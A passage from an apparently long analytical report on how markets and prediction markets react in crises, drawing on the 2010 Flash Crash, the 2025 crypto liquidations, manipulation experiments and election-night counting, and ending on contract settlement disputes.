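|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

In the first row, 45 of every 100 traders are uninformed buyers who overpay by 3.4 cents each, which earns the market maker $1.53. The ten informed traders buy only if the bank will fail, so on average two of them buy. The market maker loses 76.6 cents to each, or $1.53 in all.

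A workable spread may not exist. If uninformed traders refuse to pay more than 0.30, they stop buying once about 26% of traders are informed. Every remaining buyer then knows that the bank will fail, so a market maker can safely sell to them only at a dollar. A market maker survives only by earning more from people who trade for ordinary reasons than it loses to people with information, according to an early account quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022).

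*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives a similar result for the size of price moves. In a later summary of the model, Kyle (2023) defines a market's depth as the typical amount of uninformed trading divided by the typical size of private information. If a crisis halves uninformed trading and doubles the typical size of private information, the same order moves the price four times as far.

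Market makers cannot observe either quantity, so they have to guess from the orders that arrive. A rush of orders looks much the same whether or not the traders placing them know something.

### May 6, 2010

The best-documented case of an order book emptying began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. U.S. securities and derivatives regulators described it in a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined every regular E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, and its early analysis contributed to the regulators' report.

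At 14:32 Eastern time, when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. Press reports widely named the company as Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Waddell & Reed replied that some 250 other investors may have traded the contract that day and that it had not intended to disrupt the market.

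The seller used a program that aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. That rule assumes that heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so the program could sell nearly eight times as fast. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing contracts back and forth. The joint report found that in one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

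These traders could not have absorbed the selling. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts and 179 slower market makers. The high-frequency accounts together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, and the market makers held at most about half as many. Near the bottom, investors who were reducing their holdings sold between 10,000 and 20,000 contracts a minute, so the two groups together had room for less than a minute of selling.

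By 14:45:28 the offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's number, and the E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned, and the price rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because these traders managed their holdings during the fall much as they had on the previous three days. They also conclude that the traders made the crash worse by taking the last few contracts at each price before slower traders could reach them. They used confidential account data for the study. The regulator later closed academic access to that data, and the researchers say that others are unlikely ever to check their findings.

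Individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in several companies, and orders went to other exchanges, which had fewer offers. According to CME Group, shares of Accenture, a consulting company, traded at one cent at 14:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini's low. CME Group owns the futures exchange and had an interest in showing that the worst prices occurred elsewhere.

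Accenture's one-cent price came from a "stub quote", not from anyone's opinion of the company. Exchanges required some market makers to post prices at all times, and these firms complied by posting stub quotes so extreme that they never expected a trade. Once the serious offers had gone, orders were filled at the stub prices. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports trades at a penny and at $100,000, but also that more than 98% of the shares traded between 14:40 and 15:00 changed hands within 10% of their 14:40 prices. Someone who looked up a single company's latest price might have thought it had gone bankrupt, when an average over many trades would have shown a sharp dip.

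Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too fast. Their staff then had to decide whether to resume trading, and some told investigators they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Nobody had secret knowledge of a disaster, but, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model, a market maker who saw the whole market drop 5% in minutes could not rule out that someone did.

Firms also worried that exchanges would cancel their trades, which gave the traders best placed to end the crash a reason to stay out of the market. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 14:40 and 15:00 at a price at least 60% away from the last price before 14:40. The SEC, the U.S. securities regulator, told Congress that this affected 286 securities. A trader who had bought a $40 share for $15 and resold it for $35 would have had the purchase cancelled but not the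 sale. The trader would then have had to buy a share at about $40 to deliver it, turning a $20 profit into a $5 loss.

### Do circuit breakers help?

Market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, did not take effect on May 6 because the lowest threshold was a 10% drop in the Dow. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013, a system called "limit up–limit down" replaced these pauses. It blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Regulators also banned stub quotes and lowered the market-wide thresholds. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading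 for the day.

Kirilenko and colleagues favor short pauses followed by an auction, in which traders submit offers that the exchange matches at a single price. The pause gives market makers time to find out whether there is any news, and the auction brings buyers and sellers back together. Their main example is the five-second stop at the bottom of the crash. The recovery that followed is encouraging, but prices had already fallen far enough to attract buyers, so it may not have depended on the pause.

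Later trading halts had mixed results. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and the pauses made it harder to work out what the funds were worth. In March 2020, the 7% rule halted the whole U.S. market on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but nobody knows what would have happened without the halts.

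In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7 the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators dropped the rule, which had been in force for four trading days. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it locks them in, which economists call the magnet effect. The effect is stronger when the halt is long and the second threshold is close to the first.

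A trading halt leaves anyone who uses the price as a warning with no price instead of a possibly false one. That is an improvement if the display makes the halt obvious, but dangerous if the display keeps showing the last trade. The halt may also be informative, as it was for Morton Thiokol in 1986.

### Forced selling in October 2025

Cryptocurrency prices crashed on Friday, October 10, 2025, after President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The U.S. stock market had already closed, and cryptocurrency exchanges have no common circuit breakers. Bitcoin, which had traded near $122,000 that day, fell to about $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. Within 24 hours, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of bets, a record, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

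The news was real, but borrowing multiplied its effect. Suppose a trader puts up $10 to hold $100 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the $10, so the exchange sells the bitcoin shortly before that point, at whatever price it can get. The sale pushes the price down further and wipes out the next trader, who put up $12 to hold the same amount. Like the mutual fund's program in 2010, these sales are made regardless of price, and they happen just as market makers are pulling back.

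USDe, a token designed to stay near a dollar, fell to about $0.65 on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' collateral at the price in its own order book, so this local drop triggered more forced sales. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. If an official tied an emergency measure to one exchange's price, a drop on that exchange alone could trigger it.

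Prediction markets have some protection from such a cascade. Their traders have generally paid in full for each contract, so they can't lose more than they put in, and the exchange has no reason to force them to sell. That protection would weaken if exchanges began to lend to traders, and it doesn't stop market makers from leaving.

### Prediction market prices in the minutes after news

It is hard to find out how often prediction market order books empty when news breaks. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) notes that Polymarket's full order book records for 2024 and 2025 are not public. Outsiders can see the trades that took place but not the offers that market makers withdrew.

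Live sports provide the best substitute, because researchers know exactly when each piece of news arrived. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) matched Kalshi's prices for 1,438 professional basketball games to a minute-by-minute record of play. They used a statistical model to estimate each team's chance of winning from the score, the time left and the pre-game price, then compared changes in that estimate with changes in the live price.

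Prices almost always moved the right way on average. A three-point shot raised the scoring team's price by 3.7 cents within a minute, and taking the lead raised it by 4.5 cents. But when the benchmark estimate of a team's chance of winning moved by ten percentage points, the price typically moved only 6.4 cents in the first minute. In close games near the end, it moved only about five cents.

Part of that shortfall may come from the benchmark. It was no more accurate than Kalshi's live prices, with a Brier score of 0.164 for both, so some of the gaps between them must be the model's errors. The later movement of prices is better evidence that traders really were slow. For each ten points of shortfall, the price moved a further two points in the right direction over the next five minutes, and about three quarters of that came in the first minute. (Angelini and De Angelis also report a larger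 correction of 4.6 points after subtracting later changes in the benchmark, but temporary errors in the benchmark would inflate that figure.)

Low liquidity made the shortfall worse, especially after conspicuous events such as a change of lead. Traders in busy markets absorbed conspicuous news more fully than other news, but this advantage disappeared in the thinnest markets. These differences are statistically clear but small. A market one standard deviation less liquid than average fell short by only about 0.15 percentage points more. A trader who bought at the offered price and sold at the bid could not have profited from the delay, because the spread was larger than the drift.

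A delay of a minute or two would hardly matter in a crisis that lasts for hours, but live basketball is one of the easiest cases for a market. Everybody can see the score, and sports draw most of Kalshi's money. A contract on a military strike or a bank may have a small fraction of that trading, and the first report may be wrong. The basketball results suggest that thin markets move too little, but they do not show how large the error would be in a crisis.

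### Shares and false reports

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by about 1% within roughly two minutes, and the S&P 500 companies briefly lost about $136 billion in value. The agency and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes of the post.

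Share prices could fall by 1% without traders believing the report. If a real attack would have cut prices by 5%, traders who gave the report a one-in-five chance of being true would have pushed them down by 1%. The same fall could have come from a few trading programs reacting to the word "explosions" while most people hadn't seen the post.

Ten years later, on May 22, 2023, an image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by a verified account posing as a Bloomberg news feed. The image was probably AI-generated, and the local fire department confirmed that there had been no explosion. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The fall may have been smaller than in 2013 because the source was less trusted, but two cases are too few to tell.

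A prediction market contract on the event itself would have moved much further. If traders had given the 2013 report a 20% chance of being true, a contract on an explosion at the White House would have jumped from almost zero to 0.20, and the same rumor would have looked far more alarming.

Both false reports were short-lived because anyone near the building could see that it was intact. Traders can correct a price only as quickly as someone can check the facts, and a false report about a company's internal computer systems might go uncorrected for days. The price would then reflect how plausible the rumor sounded, which officials could judge for themselves.

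### Moving a price on purpose

The crash of May 6, 2010 also involved deliberate deception. In 2015 U.S. authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he planned to cancel, so that others would think more people wanted to sell. The derivatives regulator estimated that these orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book during part of the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash remains in dispute, because he switched off the program that placed the orders about five minutes before the market reached its low. His case does show that the orders in a book can be misleading, just as prices can.

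Prediction markets attract people who want to influence those who watch the prices. In the early twentieth century, politicians bet on themselves and their supporters bet on them too, according to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). In 2003 the economist Joseph Stiglitz objected to a planned U.S. government market on political risks in the Middle East, arguing that manipulation could create false security or false alarm. The government canceled the project.

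The best-known modern case is from Intrade, a prediction market that has since closed. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that in the last two weeks of the 2012 U.S. presidential campaign, a single trader accounted for about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney, and lost about $4 million. Romney's price was several cents higher on Intrade than on Betfair, a larger British exchange. The trader may have wanted to keep up the morale of Romney's supporters, and a campaign that spent around a billion dollars could easily have afforded the loss. But the trader may also have simply believed that Romney would win.

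Cases like this can't show what the price would have been without the trader. Rasooly and Rozzi solved that problem with an experiment on Manifold, a site where users traded a play currency they could turn into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose one of three actions for each of 817 markets. They bought Yes until the price rose by five percentage points, bought No until it fell by five, or did nothing.

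The difference between the Yes and No groups fell from ten points at first to 7.5 after a week and 6.9 after a month. After 60 days it was still 5.9 points in markets that had not yet settled, so other traders had undone only about 40% of the push.

The markets were very small. At the exchange rate of the time, none of the bets cost more than about $2, and the average market had 27 traders and about 25 cents of trading in the previous day. Much of the push may have lasted because nobody was paying attention, but the differences between markets suggest that traders also learned from the false price. Pushes faded faster in markets with more traders or comments, and where Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders an independent estimate to compare with the price. A follow-up in markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars gave broadly similar results.

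The economist Colin Camerer had found the opposite at racetracks in 1998, where the effect of large bets on random horses vanished within about 20 minutes. But he canceled his bets after about 12 minutes, and regular bettors have a good idea from past races of what the odds should be, while traders in a first-of-its-kind emergency would have no such history to go on.

When traders see unexplained buying, they reasonably infer that the buyer may know something. Manipulators exploit this inference, but it is also how an insider's purchases reveal a secret. If nobody reacted to unexplained buying, a market would be hard to manipulate, but its price would also take longer to reflect secrets.

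### Which price moves reach the news

A manipulated price does the most harm if people outside the market see it. Ibrahim and Zaki linked 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 to 6,990 English-language news articles that mentioned prediction markets. They found 918 sentences that quoted odds from an identifiable market, and 44,976 price jumps, which they defined as moves of at least five percentage points with unusually heavy trading in one direction.

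In the days after a jump, journalists quoted a market's odds about 33% more often than in the same market's ordinary weeks. The jumps may not have caused the extra quotations, because real news could have caused both. The pattern held for politics, sports, finance and cryptocurrency in both years, but not for technology, perhaps because journalists cover product announcements directly.

The strongest predictor of being quoted was how much money had already changed hands in the market, which Ibrahim and Zaki use as a measure of prominence. Its association with being quoted was nearly four times as strong as that of the jump's size, which they had expected to matter most.

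They then estimated how much a manipulator would have to spend to get a price jump quoted by journalists. They calculated how many dollars of ordinary trading usually accompany a five-point move, and divided that by the share of jumps that journalists quoted within seven days.

| | Least prominent fifth of markets | Most prominent fifth of markets |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cost of a five-point move | $5,171 | $56,927 |
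| Share of jumps quoted within seven days | 0.55% | 6.93% |
| Cost divided by share quoted | about $940,000 | about $820,000 |

The result stays between $0.7 million and $1.0 million across all five groups, because markets that are cheap to move are also unlikely to be quoted. It varies much more by subject, from $293,000 for culture to $5.58 million for sports, with politics at $455,000. These costs apply only to the 43% of examined contracts that showed a clear relationship between money and price.

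The million dollars is the average outlay per quoted move if someone pushed many markets, not a price at which anyone could buy a headline. A manipulator with one target would pay about $57,000 for a 7% chance of being quoted, and could sell the shares afterward.

Two changes could make it much cheaper to put a false price in front of news readers. First, most agreements for news organizations to display prediction market prices took effect after the period that Ibrahim and Zaki studied. If a news site shows a price automatically, no editor has to choose it, so a manipulator only has to pay to move the price. Second, a sudden crisis could draw wide attention to a market before it becomes expensive to move. A contract with $80,000 of past trading would rank as obscure in their data, but if it were the only one on a new emergency, journalists would probably look it up within the hour.

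### Do manipulators make prices better?

Some economists argue that manipulators improve a market. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and someone pushes the price of a Yes share to 50 cents. Traders who know the true chance can sell shares at 50 cents that are worth 30 cents on average, gaining an average of 20 cents on each at the manipulator's expense. In Kyle's model, a manipulator with no information is another uninformed trader from whom informed traders can profit.

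Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested price manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. They paid some participants a bonus for a higher price, and prices were no less accurate than in markets without the bonus. The other participants could adjust because they knew that manipulators were present and which way they would push the price, whereas traders in a crisis would know neither of these things.

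The reward for correcting a small push is also low. Ibrahim and Zaki put the typical cost of a five-point move, across all the markets where they could measure it, at $21,773. A manipulator who spent that much to raise a price from 0.20 to 0.25 would buy roughly 97,000 shares at an average of 0.225. If the true chance was 20%, the manipulator's expected loss would be about 2.5 cents a share, or $2,400 in total. Traders on the other side could expect to share only that amount, before fees, for finding out that the price was wrong. Pushing the price to 0.30 would cost twice as much, and the expected loss would be three to four times as large.

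Traders therefore have much more reason to correct large distortions than small ones. This fits Rasooly and Rozzi's suggestion that the price changes they made lasted partly because a five-point move looked plausible. A manipulator who pushed a price from 0.20 to nearly 1 would give other traders the chance of a large profit from betting against the move. Holding a price at 0.04 when it should be 0.09 would offer them very little profit, but it could keep the price below the point at which a cheap precaution becomes worthwhile.

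Correcting a false price also takes time and ready money. Traders had two weeks to compare Romney's prices on Intrade and Betfair, but the gap remained, partly because many people could not easily use both exchanges. In an emergency that lasts an afternoon, only people who already have accounts and cash on the exchange can correct a false price, and they must be confident enough of the facts to bet against a stranger who may know more.

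## Election nights: reading a partial count

A partial election count is much easier to check than a rumor of an explosion, because officials announce it area by area and everyone sees it at once. But the first areas to report are rarely typical. In Britain's June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the first result came from Gibraltar, which voted overwhelmingly to remain. Anyone who projected that result onto the whole country would have expected Remain to win by a landslide, but it lost.

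Small places tend to finish counting early, and local rules decide whether postal votes come first or last. Traders therefore need to compare each result with what they expected from that place, and estimate how much of any surprise is likely to recur elsewhere.

### Comparing each area with its forecast

Suppose a country votes Yes or No on some proposal, and only its two cities have reported.

| Area | Votes | Forecast for Yes | Result for Yes |
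|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 100,000 | 36% | 40% |
| Second city | 100,000 | 42% | 45% |
| Towns | 300,000 | 50% | still counting |
| Countryside | 200,000 | 54% | still counting |

Yes has only 42.5% of the votes counted so far, but those votes come from two cities that forecasters expected to vote No. Yes beat its forecast by four points in one city and three in the other. If it also beats its forecast by 3.5 points in the towns and the countryside, it wins with 51.5%.

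Yes needs 53.0% of the remaining votes, and the forecasts give it 51.6%, so it wins if at least 40% of the cities' average surprise recurs elsewhere. Whether that is likely depends on why the forecasts were wrong. The surprise should recur if the polls underestimated Yes everywhere, but it may not if a popular mayor campaigned for Yes.

Let ρ be the share of the variance in forecast errors that comes from a cause common to the whole country. If every area's forecast is equally uncertain, then after *m* results the best estimate of the surprise in an area still counting is the average surprise so far multiplied by

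*m*ρ / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.3, a trader who has seen two results should expect 46% of the surprise in them to carry over to the areas that haven't reported, which puts Yes slightly ahead. After ten results, the share rises to 81%. If ρ is 0.01, the share is only 9% after ten results, and the trader would learn almost nothing until most areas had reported.

### The referendum night of 2016

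Auld and Linton (2017), in *The behaviour of betting and currency markets*, used this kind of reasoning to work out when traders could have known that Britain had voted to leave. On June 7, about two weeks before the vote, the political scientist Chris Hanretty had published forecasts for 378 of the 382 voting areas. Auld and Linton shifted these forecasts to match a YouGov poll released just after voting closed, which put Leave at 48.4%. They allowed for a typical error of five points in the national figure and for unexpected turnout, and estimated from past general elections that ρ was at least 0.288. After each result, their model updated the forecasts for the areas still counting and recalculated the chance of a Leave victory.

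By 01:17 ten areas had reported, and Leave had beaten its forecast in eight of them. The average surprise was 3.2 points, according to a later article by Auld. By the simple formula above, about 80% of that surprise should carry over to the national vote, raising Leave's expected share from 48.4% to about 51%. In the main version of the full model, the chance of a Leave victory reached 95% at 01:44, after 15 results, and 99% at 02:03, after 33. The BBC projected the result at 04:40.

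Prices took much longer to adjust. Betfair odds implied about a 10% chance of Leave when voting closed. Low liquidity probably doesn't explain the delay, since traders matched £51 million of bets on Betfair in seven hours and traded about $5.5 billion of pound futures.

The 2017 working paper found that Betfair's prices lagged the model by an average of 113 minutes and the pound lagged it by 185, so the betting market appeared to lead the currency market by more than an hour. It also described a nearly riskless trade between the two markets that would have returned up to 7% in about two hours. But the paper's Betfair times were off by an hour. After a published correction in 2023, Auld puts both markets about three hours behind the results, with neither clearly ahead. Most of the apparent profit probably came from comparing prices an hour apart.

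Some of the gap between the model and the prices existed before the first result. A forecast that Leave would get 48.4% of the vote, with a typical error of five points, implies about a 37% chance of a Leave victory, almost four times Betfair's figure. But this initial difference can't explain why prices lagged by hours. A trader who started at 10% and gave the results the same weight as the model did would have reached about 78% by 01:44 and 95% by 02:03.

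Auld calculates that the model would have been as slow as the prices only if ρ had been between zero and 0.01, which would mean that a surprise in Sunderland was almost no help in predicting the vote in Swindon. He concludes that traders were irrational and "could not believe" what was happening. The evidence that they were slow is strong, because lowering ρ to 0.18, which Auld and Linton consider implausibly low, delayed the model's 95% mark only to 02:05, and other changes in the assumptions had less effect.

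However, the model was built after the event and tested on a single night, when the early surprise turned out to be national. That one test can't show how often the method would make a trader confident of the wrong result. An early surprise can also be local, as traders found in the 2020 U.S. election.

### The exit polls of 2004

Exit polls, in which interviewers ask people leaving polling stations how they voted, can also be unrepresentative. Around 15:00 Eastern time on Election Day in 2004, leaked exit polls showed President George W. Bush losing to John Kerry. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Partisan Impacts on the Economy*, tracked prices every ten minutes from noon until the next morning. After the leak, a TradeSports contract that paid $10 if Bush won fell from $5.50 to $3.00, and S&P 500 futures fell by nearly 1%. As votes were counted, the contract rose to $9.50 by midnight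 and the futures gained about 1.5%.

The firms that ran the polls later concluded that the polls were wrong mainly because Kerry's voters had been more willing to talk to the interviewers. More trading would not have corrected this, because the error was in the information traders had. People made 13,366 trades in the Bush and Kerry contracts that day and night, and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell averaged only half a percent of the payout.

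TradeSports traders discounted the leaked polls. They lowered their estimate of Bush's chance of winning from 55% to 30%, which is the right change if such polls were nearly three times as likely with Kerry winning as with Bush winning. That seems a reasonable weight for a leaked poll.

An observer watching only the stock market would have been misled further. Snowberg and colleagues estimate that shares were worth 1.5% to 2% more under Bush than under Kerry, so a 25-point fall in Bush's chances should have lowered share prices by about half a percent. Prices fell by nearly twice that, which implied that Bush had almost no chance of winning, though other news may also have moved them that afternoon.

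Stocks appeared to move slightly before the prediction market, both when the polls leaked and when the count contradicted them. Traders in both markets were reacting to the same leak, so the second price added almost no evidence about the vote. An official who didn't realize this might have taken the agreement between the two markets as confirmation that Bush was losing.

### Three presidential nights

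News organizations call a U.S. presidential race long before officials certify it. The table compares the Associated Press's calls with the winner's price on the main exchanges. All times are Eastern, and the times for prices are approximate.

| | 2016 (Trump) | 2020 (Biden) | 2024 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's price before the count | below 0.20 | 0.60–0.65 | about 0.60 |
| Passes 0.5 | about 22:00 | above at the start, below from mid-evening, above again early on Wednesday | above from the start |
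| Passes 0.9 | around midnight | by Friday | before midnight |
| Associated Press calls the race | Wednesday, 02:29 | Saturday, 11:26 | Wednesday, 05:34 |

A contract's price can cross the same threshold at different times on different exchanges. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, found that in 2024 the average gap between platforms on the same contract was 6.2 percentage points. When prices are climbing 30 points an hour, a gap that size means the price on one exchange reaches the threshold about twelve minutes after the other.

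In 2016 and 2024, a market price of 0.9 came hours before the Associated Press called the race, but the agency's standard is stricter. It calls a race only when it is certain that the trailing candidate cannot catch up, whereas one in ten outcomes priced at 0.9 should fail to happen if prices are well calibrated. The market's lead also depends on which news organization it is compared with. Fox News called the 2024 race at 01:47, almost four hours before the Associated Press.

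Traders who read the count correctly could still misjudge how the stock market would respond. On election night in 2016, S&P 500 futures fell by about 5% as Trump's chances rose, but the index closed higher the next day.

#### The swing to Trump in 2020

Joe Biden began the night of November 3, 2020, as the favorite on the betting exchanges. By mid-evening Donald Trump had overtaken him, and Trump's price later rose above 0.70. Trump remained the favorite for several hours, but Biden won the election.

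The first cause was Florida, which counts quickly. Hillary Clinton had won Miami-Dade, its largest county, by 29 points in 2016, but Biden won it by only seven. Some of that surprise was national, since polls had overestimated Biden in many states, and he won Wisconsin, Arizona and Georgia by less than a percentage point each. But much of it came from Cuban Americans and other Hispanic voters in South Florida, who had few counterparts in Wisconsin or Pennsylvania. Traders who applied the whole surprise to those states made the opposite mistake from traders in the Brexit market. Using a single value of ρ for every pair of places would not have helped, because Miami's result is better evidence about places that resemble Miami. Auld and Linton tried a version of their model in which surprises carried over more strongly between areas with similar forecasts, and it reached 95% even sooner on the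 referendum night, at 01:15.

The order of counting was the other cause. Democrats voted by mail much more than Republicans that year, and Pennsylvania and Wisconsin did not let officials start processing mail ballots until Election Day, so most of the votes those states reported first were cast in person and favored Trump. In Ohio and North Carolina, which reported many early and mail votes first, Biden led at the start and then lost. Early leads were therefore not comparable across states.

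Early on Wednesday Trump led in Pennsylvania by about 675,000 votes. If 1.4 million mail ballots were still uncounted and Biden won 75% of them, he would gain a net 700,000 votes and move ahead. Biden eventually won the state by about 80,000 votes. Analysts had warned for weeks that early counts would exaggerate Trump's support, but traders had to combine that information with the surprise from Florida. In a close race, a small error in the expected split of the mail ballots could also change the predicted winner. If Biden had won only 70% of the ballots in this example, he would have fallen 115,000 votes short.

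Biden became the favorite again early on Wednesday, around the time Milwaukee reported its mail ballots. But his price did not reach 90 cents until about Friday, when he moved ahead in Georgia and Pennsylvania. On some exchanges it stayed well below a dollar for weeks after the Associated Press called the race, because traders could still bet on a reversal in court.

An alarm set at 0.5 would have gone off for Trump in all three years and been wrong in one. Three elections are too few to estimate how often such reversals happen, but they suggest that a reader should check which votes caused a price move before acting on it.

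### Different prices for the same election

On election night, traders on every exchange see the same count at the same time. They also see the same polls and news in the weeks before, but in 2024 the exchanges' prices did not move together during those weeks. In *Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, prices pointed to the correct outcome in 93% of markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

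Those figures partly reflect which questions each exchange chose to list. Polymarket, especially, had many contracts on matters such as exact winning margins or whether a candidate would say a certain word. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that, after adjusting for question type, Clinton and Huang found no significant difference in accuracy between Kalshi and Polymarket, although PredictIt remained more accurate. Markets with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

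Kalshi's head of media relations, Jack Such, objected in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that accuracy should mean calibration, and that Kalshi is almost perfectly accurate by that measure. He is right about calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated exchange gets some questions "wrong". But his claim about Kalshi's accuracy is doubtful for politics, where Le found that its prices understated the chances of likely outcomes.

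Clinton replied that accuracy mattered less than the finding that exchanges priced the same presidential contract differently and that the daily changes in those prices were largely unrelated. A Harris share and a Trump share should together cost a dollar, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they did not, and opportunities to profit from such gaps peaked in the last two weeks. On Polymarket, prices in 58% of the national presidential markets tended to reverse the previous day's move. Clinton takes this as a sign that traders were often reacting to one another instead of to political news.

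Calibration does not refute that criticism, because prices can be right on average and still jump around for no reason from day to day. But some of the evidence for the criticism is weaker than it looks. DL News treats it as an error that contracts on a Democratic win by 6–7% and a Republican win by 6–7% sometimes rose together, but both should rise if traders come to think a very close race is less likely. Also, on a day with little real news, most price movement will be noise, even on a good exchange.

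Some price gaps between platforms lasted because traders could not legally or cheaply close them. Aktuğ and Torul point out that U.S. residents could not use Betfair and that money on one platform could not cover a bet on another. They compared prices on nine platforms every five minutes and estimated where lasting price changes began. They attributed nearly 85% of the information behind those changes to Polymarket and Betfair together, and no more than 11% to any traditional bookmaker. Polymarket tended to lead over five minutes and Betfair over an hour.

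This is compatible with Clinton and Huang's result, because prices on different exchanges can follow the same trend over months while their daily movements have little in common. During a crisis, a jump on one exchange is therefore weak evidence of news until other exchanges follow, and a bookmaker's unchanged odds are no evidence that nothing has happened.

### November 3, 2026

The 2026 midterm elections tested much larger markets. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that people bet more than $1.48 billion on the day's elections and that Kalshi's volume for the whole cycle passed $2.5 billion, compared with $1.3 billion in 2024. Democrats won both the House and the Senate. *The House Won, Sort Of* (Wilson, 2026) puts Kalshi's odds of those wins at about 93% and 74% going into Election Day.

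Kalshi's prices gave readers useful information before the first result, but polls gave much of it too. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that prices were no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the race. They did better near Election Day, when the polls and forecasts were getting out of date. That advantage is the most relevant to a crisis, because traders can react to news that arrives after the last survey.

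The exchanges also had conspicuous misses. Reuters names South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican Darline Graham. *What prediction markets told us about the midterm election* (Fraser, 2026) reports experts' criticism that the exchanges missed historic and surprise wins. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's forecasts were about 98% accurate. Polymarket could have been that accurate overall and still missed surprise wins, because most races have an obvious favorite.

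Accounts of the night focus on speed. Kelly Ye, head of research at the trading platform Talos, told Reuters that the markets had priced the outcome "within hours". Crilly (2026) writes in *Four parties and a funeral* that Kalshi "called it early all evening" while traditional forecasters hesitated. Speed alone is a poor test, as 2020 showed. A proper test would record when a candidate's price first passed 0.9 in every race, and count how many of those candidates lost or fell back below 0.5 before the call. It would also count the minutes when an outage kept people from trading or seeing a current price.

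### When the first reports of an incident are unrepresentative

The first reports of an acute AI incident would probably be as unrepresentative as the first votes counted. Suppose a faulty AI agent has damaged the systems of some of the 1,000 companies that use it. The first 20 companies to report have the largest security teams, and eight of them have found damage. At that rate, 400 companies would be affected. But that estimate would be too high if these 20 gave the agent unusually wide access, or too low if they have unusually good defenses.

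Election traders can correct for this because they already have a published forecast for each area. The equivalent here would be a record of who usually reports problems. If these 20 companies normally account for a fifth of damage reports from the agent's users, their eight reports point to about 40 affected companies rather than 400. That estimate assumes this incident is spread among companies in the same way as ordinary faults. A similar assumption failed when traders applied Miami's result to Wisconsin.

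Several prices could also move together because traders on every exchange had read the same company's statement, as happened with the leaked exit polls. Missing reports would be harder to interpret than on an election night, when traders know which areas are still counting and roughly how many votes each has left. A company that has reported nothing may be unharmed or may not have checked for harm.

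## Resolution: deciding what happened while the facts are disputed

Traders seldom doubt how an exchange will settle election contracts, because officials certify a winner, but most emergencies have no such official. When U.S. forces seized Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, everyone agreed that the raid had happened, but Polymarket traders disagreed about whether it was an "invasion". More than $10 million had gone into contracts that depended on the answer. Traders who expect such a dispute adjust the price they are willing to pay for a contract.

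### How doubt about settlement enters a price

Suppose an event has probability *p*. Let *a* be the chance that the exchange settles the contract as No although the event happened, and *c* the chance that it settles as Yes although the event did not happen. The fair price is then

price = *p* (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) *c*

If *p* is 0.60, *a* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.05, the price is 0.45 + 0.02, or 0.47. An official who uses 0.5 as an alarm threshold would see no alarm, even though traders think the event is more likely than not.

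To recover the probability, a reader would have to calculate (price − *c*) / (1 − *a* − *c*), but no exchange publishes *a* or *c*. The same price of 0.47 fits very different beliefs about the event:

| Chance that a real event settles as No | Chance that a non-event settles as Yes | Probability behind a price of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
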